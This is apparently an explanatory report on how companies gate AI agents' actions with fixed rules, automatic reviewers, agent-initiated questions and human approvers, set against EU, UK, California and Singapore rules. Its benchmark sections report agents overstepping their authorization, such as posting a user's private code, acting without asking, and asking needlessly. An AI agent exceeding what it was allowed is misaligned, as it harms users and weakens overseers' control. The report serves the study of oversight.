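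Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, manual approval could still be safer overall. For example, if the safety system flagged 1% of manual approval sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and missed no serious harm, then serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Under the same assumption that no serious harm was missed, manual approval is safer whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The difference could be that large because agents in auto mode work longer without interruption and have more time to do something the system would flag.

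The sample also includes only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that, among sessions the system flagged, the harm was less often severe and unrequested in auto mode.

### A reviewer that can execute, ask or refuse

Many automatic reviewers can only call an action safe or unsafe. That puts an action that nobody should take in the same category as one that is fine if the user wants it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small language model to choose between three answers for each action, according to 14 patterns:

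| Answer | Patterns | Example from an accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The action only reads, makes one contained change, has a target that earlier steps have settled, or makes a routine edit such as a new name | Open an invoice |
| Ask | A vital detail is missing, authority is unclear, the effect is large and irreversible, the target is ambiguous, or nobody has checked the current state | Pay "Hartmann" when two suppliers have that name |
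| Refuse | The action leaks data, tampers with audit records, steals credentials, targets a person or disables a service | Destroy records before an audit |

The model gives each answer a probability. If "refuse" is the most likely answer, the software refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two by computing

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q reaches a threshold that the company has set. Suppose the model gives 60% to "execute", 30% to "ask" and 10% to "refuse". Then q is 0.67, so the software would run the action with a threshold of 0.5 and ask a person with a threshold of 0.7. A company can raise the threshold for payments and lower it for drafts without retraining the model, and neither change affects what the software refuses.

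At a threshold of 0.68, Safety Sentry asked about 5% of the test actions it should have run, and ran 5% of those it should have asked about. It refused 93% of the actions it should have refused. On an email service not in its training, it asked needlessly 16.5% of the time and failed to ask 7.7% of the time, so a company should expect more errors with unfamiliar tools.

Chen and colleagues also tested general models without special training. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, asked needlessly 13.5% of the time and failed to ask 14.8% of the time on the main test. This comparison favours Safety Sentry, because its training examples followed the same 14 patterns as the test. Two language models applied the patterns, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn someone's definition of when to ask,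 but it can't show that the definition is right.

The researchers chose 0.68 because it minimized the sum of the two error rates, which treats a needless question and a missed one as equally bad. For large payments, a needless question costs an accounts department about one euro and a missed one could cost 30,000 euros, so the department should choose a higher threshold and accept more questions.

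### Leaving the decision to the agent

The agent often has information that a rule or a reviewer lacks. For example, an agent that has read the invoices may be the only one to notice that the company has two suppliers called Hartmann. But the model that decides whether to ask is the same one that may have misunderstood the task.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how ten models decide when to ask. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some background and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most of the scenarios belong to 48 matched pairs, in which the two scenarios differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail image to the trash or to delete it permanently.

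The effect of each feature is the change in how often a model chose to act:

| What changed within the pair | Change in how often the ten models acted |
|---|---|
| Scope: the user no longer asked for this action | Down by 78 to 100 percentage points |
| Reversibility: nobody could undo the action | Down by 17 to 63 points |
| Stakes: a mistake would cost more | Down by 0 to 65 points |
| Visibility: other people would see the result | Between 17 points down and 2 points up |

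The models responded strongly to scope. They would rarely move a meeting if a user asked only for a review of tomorrow's calendar. Scope had less effect on three computer science students who judged the same scenarios, and their votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. The models' weak response to visibility is more worrying for an agent that writes to customers and suppliers.

The figures for reversibility and stakes are rough because in 13 of those 24 pairs something else changed too, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally left out those 13, the effect of higher stakes fell from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

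The models erred in both directions. Depending on the model, they acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of those where most would have acted. The students' views are only a reference point, because the students often disagreed.

Agents are also less predictable than rules. Pochampally asked the models the same question in five equivalent forms, and the choice of form made a difference of 52.5 points in how often one small model acted. For Claude Opus 4.8, the largest difference was 4.2 points, so a company would have to measure this effect in the model it uses.

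### Asking less when the work is real

A model may not ask for permission even when it says it would. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, where they could stop and ask the user a question at any time. All ten models asked for permission less often during these tasks than when they judged a proposed action. The rate fell most for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 47.5% to 4.2%, and least for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 19.2% to 15.8%.

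Part of the drop may come from how the models were tested. When they judged an action, they saw it written out, with "ask for permission" as one of the options. In the tasks, they had to come up with the action themselves, and nothing mentioned permission. Real work is more like the tasks, so a company that wants to know how often its agent will ask for permission should watch it work rather than have it judge written examples.

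The models did far better when they had written rules for when to ask. Pochampally gave three of them explicit policies, and they chose correctly between acting and asking 97.3% to 100% of the time. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also chose correctly at all 17 decision points taken from a set of customer-service tasks.

Companies therefore have reason to put their approval rules in the agent's instructions as well as in the software that enforces them. The agent can then ask early, before it has built a plan around a step that the software will block. The instructions can't replace the software, because these tests were short and Summer Yue's clear instruction to OpenClaw failed in a long session.

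### How often agents overstep

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when nothing outside the model stops them. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts some of the user's private code on the forum from the user's account.

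The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in all. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Ordinary work should produce a lower rate, because the tasks came from cases where agents had gone wrong. But the researchers counted only the overreach they had defined beforehand for each task, so they may have missed other instances.

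More reasoning hardly reduced the rate of overreach, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents also overreached in 19.1% of the tasks they completed, which a manager who judges an agent only by its finished work would miss.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of task. Asking may not be the cause, though, because agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far. In Yan's experiment, real users approved many such proposals, so asking would probably help them less.

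About three-quarters of the overreach happened in runs where the agent hadn't asked anything beforehand. A company that required approval only when the agent requested it would have had no chance to stop those actions.

### Which method suits which decision

Fixed rules suit decisions that depend on something software can read, such as an amount, an account number or the name of a tool, and where the company wants the same answer every time. An automatic reviewer suits actions that take too many forms for rules, such as commands and scripts. The agent is best placed to ask about gaps and conflicts that it discovers during the work. For the accounts agent, the division could look like this:

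| Situation | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open an invoice | Fixed rule | Goes ahead |
| Pay more than 10,000 euros, or change a supplier's bank details | Fixed rule | A person approves |
| Permanently delete last year's invoices | Fixed rule | Refused |
| Email a file to an outside address | Fixed rule, with a reviewer's warning about the contents | A person approves |
| Run a script that reorganises the invoice folder | Automatic reviewer | Goes ahead, waits for a person or stops |
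| Find two suppliers called Hartmann | The agent | The agent asks which one the clerk meant |

The methods work best in a fixed order, with rules first. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks its deny and ask rules before an action reaches the automatic reviewer, so the reviewer can't approve something that a rule reserves for a person. The company should apply the same principle throughout, letting a reviewer or an agent add approval requests but not remove any that a rule requires.

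The forged 30,000-euro invoice shows why the order matters. The agent treats the invoice as genuine, so it doesn't ask for approval. An automatic reviewer might accept the director's instruction to pay Hartmann as consent. The fixed rule stops the payment because of its amount, whether or not the invoice is forged. It wouldn't stop a forged invoice for 300 euros, so the company also needs a rule that holds any payment to an account not on record. Neither rule covers a script that copies the payroll file to a public website, but a reviewer would probably flag it.

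Adding one method can weaken another. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which reduces interruptions but makes the agent itself less cautious. A company that uses such a mode for payments or customer data should write more "ask" rules to make up for the questions the agent no longer asks.

When the agent does ask, the answer alone shouldn't be enough to pass the approval gate. In 227 of Pochampally's task runs that ended with a question, the software replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." Only 120 of the questions were simple requests for permission, and the agent nearly always went ahead after those. The other 107 offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed permission with a request for facts, so it was unclear what the yes covered. If a clerk answers yes to "Should I pay Hartmann now or wait for the credit note?", the gate should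 still show the exact amount and account before any money leaves.

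## What law and governance research ask of human oversight

For some kinds of work, the law requires a person to do the reviewing, so a company can't leave it all to software, even though Anthropic's automatic reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Most of these laws regulate a kind of AI system or a kind of decision about people, rather than an agent's individual actions. Payment law is unusual in regulating each transaction, tying a customer's consent to one amount and one payee.

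### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight duty to the system. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing whether private individuals are creditworthy. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so most of the accounts agent's work falls outside Article 14. If the company also let the agent assess which private customers may pay in instalments, Article 14 would cover it.

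Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the maker may build them in or leave some for the customer to carry out.

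The power to override an agent's output does little once the agent has acted on it. A clerk can disregard a recommendation to refuse instalments, but cannot take back an email the agent has already sent to the customer. In *The Interposition Problem* (2026), an individual's post on a European Commission discussion forum, Valente argues that article 14 suits systems that advise people but fails for agents, which act before anyone reviews them. This goes too far, because article 14 also requires a way to interrupt the system and measures that match its autonomy. Holding irreversible actions for approval is the natural way to meet those requirements, but article 14 does not prescribe it.

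Article 14 comes closest to regulating single actions in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, the guards have to wait for both confirmations before acting. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

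The word "separately" is important because a second approver helps less if they tend to agree with the first. Two approvers who each caught 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were independent, but only 13.6% if the second always agreed with the first.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 will cover a system in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended Act also includes agentic AI in a list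 of technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, which suggests that lawmakers expect some agents to be high-risk.

Organisations that use a high-risk system will have their own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that gave the job to a trainee with no power to refuse would break this rule even if the trainee never approved a bad decision.

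### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to have software alone make a decision about them if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right applies whatever kind of system produced the decision.

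In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

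The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the details as trade secrets and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application.

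The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores because it would not have made the decision, and the lender could not explain them because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated them. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

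For example, the accounts agent might score customers who want to pay in instalments, with a clerk making the final decision. The court in SCHUFA did not decide how much a clerk in the same company has to do, because the case concerned scores that one company sent to another. But it refused to treat the score as mere preparation just because someone else took the last step. If the clerk refuses every customer with a low score, it could be argued on the same grounds that the agent's score is the real decision.

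The clerk could agree with most scores and still be reviewing each case, but the company would need to show what other information the clerk considered and what happened when that information contradicted the score.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

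The Act generally lets companies automate significant decisions if they tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not count token involvement as meaningful. The test in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, which is a review that someone can request after an automated decision. An approval gate can provide involvement, but a decision that a person reviews only after a complaint is still solely automated.

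The guidance that the ICO published for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), also limits what counts as a decision. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, a decision has to involve some evaluation of personal information, not just apply a rule that a person has already set. Software that refuses instalments to anyone with an unpaid bill might therefore fall outside the rules, while an agent that weighs a customer's payment history would be covered. The law firm Knights, in *What new ICO and CMA guidance means*, expects the rules to cover agents that make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement.

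Companies can overestimate how much their reviewers do. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

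California's test is more concrete. The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2025 regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. To count as involved, a human reviewer must do three things:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

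If nobody does this for a significant decision, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Significant decisions include those about jobs, housing, healthcare and lending (which covers instalment plans). Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The UK Act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An approval button that people press without thinking would pass this test but fail California's and the ICO's.

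### Singapore's guidance on single actions

IMDA's framework for agents is guidance with no legal force, but it covers the question that these laws mostly leave open, which is when an agent should stop and ask. It recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- **High-stakes:** editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability
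- **Irreversible:** permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- **Atypical:** using a database outside the agent's normal work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- **User-defined:** whatever else the user wants to see first, such as purchases above a certain amount

Read literally, the irreversible category would require approval for every 300-euro payment and every thank-you email, so a company should apply it together with its sensitivity scores. The atypical category covers unusual actions that a score for each action misses. For example, a 900-euro payment may be routine for one supplier but ten times the usual amount for another, and software can detect this by comparing the payment with earlier ones to the same supplier.

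IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. It suggests that people edit complicated plans instead of only accepting or rejecting them, and give written reasons for decisions on high-risk actions. A clerk who has to write "account number matches the March invoice" is more likely to have looked at the number, although people can paste in the same sentence every time.

The framework also recommends that companies audit their approvers by tracking how long they take to respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate). A low override rate or very quick answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. Companies can also look for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

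A low override rate, like the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users, may only mean that the agent is reliable. Response times are more useful when the company compares different kinds of request. A clerk who takes four seconds over both a 300-euro payment and a 30,000-euro one probably isn't checking the account number on the larger payment. Valente similarly proposes checking whether approval rates vary between categories of action. Neither measure shows how many bad actions get through, so a company still needs test requests to find out.

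IMDA describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent sets permissions for CodeBuddy, a programming agent that its engineers use:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts until the session ends |
| Run a command | Approval, which then holds permanently for that project or command |
| Make a network request | Approval |
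| Use an outside tool | Allow, ask or deny rules, with an extra trust check when someone first connects the tool's server |

Users and organisations can adjust the defaults to match each project's sensitivity, because the same edit can do more harm in one project than in another. A prototype with no access to live systems may justify looser settings, while a project with access to passwords or customer data needs stricter ones.

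The time limits are harder to justify. Approval of an edit, which programmers can usually undo, expires after a session, but approval of a command, which might delete or send data, does not. Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring commands as they run. If someone has approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

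CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, it tells the user that a command will back up a database and calls this a "read-only operation". The command doesn't change the database, but it does create a second copy of the data, which someone then has to protect. IMDA doesn't report how many bad commands Tencent's engineers catch with these explanations.

The table compares the three approaches for five actions a company's agent might take. The entries on the AI Act and the GDPR are interpretations of the general rules, and courts have not yet tested them on agents.

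| What the agent does | AI Act: is the system high-risk? | GDPR: is this a significant decision about a person? | IMDA: should a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier company 30,000 euros | No | No | Yes |
| Permanently delete last year's invoices | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse a private customer instalments after assessing their credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reject applicants for a job in accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
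| Withhold a freelancer's pay because the invoice looks forged | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, if it may create liability |

Neither European law covers the forged 30,000-euro invoice, because both protect people's health, safety and rights, and the loss here is the company's own money. The company has to write its own approval rules for the actions that could cost it the most.

### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

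An approval is easier to enforce and audit if the software can identify which agent is acting and for whom. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique, verifiable identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. The agent's authority should be narrow, limited in time and impossible to pass on to another agent.

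In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The centre asks for ideas, including on how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who authorises an action. The paper does not require human approval of agents' actions.

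### Whether a reflexive yes is oversight

Suppose a clerk has answered 60 requests this afternoon and approves the next one without reading it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an effective overseer:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person can find out what they need to know about the situation.
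- **Self-control:** the person is able to act on their own judgement.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role is for.

The clerk has causal power, because the payment doesn't go through until the clerk answers. If the screen shows both account numbers, the clerk also has epistemic access. Tiredness may have weakened the clerk's self-control, and a manager who praises people for clearing the queue may have changed the clerk's intentions. Each failure needs a different remedy. Even a motivated clerk needs a screen that shows more than "Pay Hartmann's June invoice" to judge the payment, but a better screen won't help if the clerk only wants to finish work.

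By these standards, a clerk who approves actions reflexively is not overseeing them. The law can require the first two conditions fairly easily, since an inspector can check what the approval screen shows and what authority the clerk has. Attention and motivation are harder to inspect, which is one reason to measure how often clerks catch actions that should be rejected.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of moral responsibility to give two conditions for meaningful control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

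Neither condition requires someone to approve each action. A fixed rule that refuses payments to accounts not on record responds to the company's reason for caution even when nobody is watching. A clerk's reflexive approval does not, because the clerk would also have approved the forged invoice. On this account, a company can have more control with a good rule and no approver than with an inattentive approver and no rule.

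People who expect different things from an approval may also disagree about whether it works. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles a person can have in an automated decision and argue that lawmakers should specify which they want. The last column of the table applies these roles to the clerk who clicks yes without reading.

| Role | What the person is there for | Does a reflexive yes achieve it? |
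|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors and bias | No |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system in an emergency | No |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | To respect the people whom the decision affects | No |
| Accountability | To bear responsibility | On paper |
| Stand-in | To show that a human took part | Yes |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Slightly |
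| Warm body | To preserve a human job | Yes |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | No |

A company that wants errors caught should therefore not treat an approver's signature as evidence that they were. The approver's roles can also conflict, because adding friction by slowing the agent down may create a queue that leaves less time to correct each error.

### Whether an automatic reviewer can replace the person

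An automatic reviewer can't carry out these legal duties by itself. The AI Act assigns oversight to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, and the UK and California tests require human involvement. Under the GDPR, a decision that one program makes and another checks is still solely automated. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but only in addition to human oversight.

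The reviewer can still help the clerk. If it shows that a customer's credit score rests on someone else's unpaid bill, the clerk can interpret the score better, which is one of the aims of article 14. The reviewer can also select cases for the clerk, but the company then needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for the refusals that have no human involvement. If the agent proposes to refuse 1,000 applications for instalments and the reviewer sends only the 50 most doubtful ones to a clerk, the other 950 refusals need an exception.

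Blocking an action can also be a significant decision. If the automatic reviewer stops a freelancer's payment as suspected fraud and nobody reviews the block, the freelancer may be unable to pay the rent. The GDPR's examples of harmful automated decisions include refusals, though companies usually treat refusal as the safe default. A company should quickly send blocks like this one to a person, even if it lets the software block other payments by itself.

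These laws can therefore require a person even where software would catch more errors. This makes more sense if the review has aims besides catching errors. For example, a customer may have repaid a debt that still appears in the data, and a clerk can listen to the explanation, reconsider the decision and give reasons. Those benefits matter much less for a command that deletes files or a payment to a supplier, where the main aim is to stop mistakes. No AI or data protection rule described here prevents the company from relying on an automatic reviewer for those actions.

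### Who answers when the approver could not judge

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby person who had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and made the accident worse, and early accounts blamed human error. A clerk is in a similar position when an approval screen shows the agent's description of a payment instead of the real account number.

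Valente describes another version, in which the wording, timing or design of a request makes refusal so hard that the agent effectively decides. A clerk who can approve with one click but must explain every refusal in writing is under this kind of pressure. If the company asks for reasons, it should do so for both approvals and refusals, as IMDA suggests for high-risk actions.

The AI Act and the GDPR place their duties on organisations, so an employee who approves an action does not take on those duties. Within the company, the tracing condition suggests looking for the people who understood the arrangement and could have changed it. The head of finance should answer for the forged payment if they knew that clerks answered 200 requests a day from a screen without account numbers. It would also be fair to hold an approver partly responsible for ignoring a clear warning despite having time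 to check it.

Sometimes no available person could judge an action, however well the approval screen presents it. Forbidding the action is then more honest than asking someone to approve it. Before Dayos, the software company in IMDA's report, gives its agent any work, it considers whether a person could realistically review each step, along with severity and reversibility. The agent resolves the simplest tickets alone and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data. It may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings and permissions.

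### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. In the studies reviewed, people often miss an algorithm's errors and also override it when it is right. Green argues that requiring oversight therefore causes harm by making flawed systems look safe. It also lets agencies cite human oversight to defend a system, then blame the human overseer when the system fails.

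Green would make institutions responsible instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

One objection is that approving a system in advance can't correct errors in individual cases. An agency may have good evidence for a system and still refuse benefits to someone whose file contains another person's debts. Green's proposal doesn't abolish human review, but it gives that person less protection than a right to have someone reconsider the decision.

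Other researchers accept much of the evidence and draw a milder conclusion. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail, as democracies do with officials. He also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards, because they need different safeguards. Crootof and her co-authors, like Sterz and colleagues, think people can be useful if their role is clear and their working conditions fit it.

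The studies behind Green's argument mostly concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer often has no better information than the algorithm. A clerk comparing two account numbers has an easier job. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so a company can't assume that reviewers will decide easy cases correctly.

The evidence requirement also works well for agents. Before an accounts department cites human approval as its reason for letting an agent make large payments, it could test its clerks by mixing 100 forged payments with a realistic number of genuine ones, with no money able to move. If the clerks stop 90 of the forgeries, their approval is a real safeguard. If they stop 14, approval protects very little even though a person approves every payment, and the department should change the approval screen, add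 a fixed rule or withhold the payment tool.

Public review is harder to apply to private companies, since voters don't decide how a company pays its suppliers. The people who bear the risk could do the review instead. An audit committee could examine the test results for payments, and employee representatives could examine those for an agent that handles payroll or screens job applicants.
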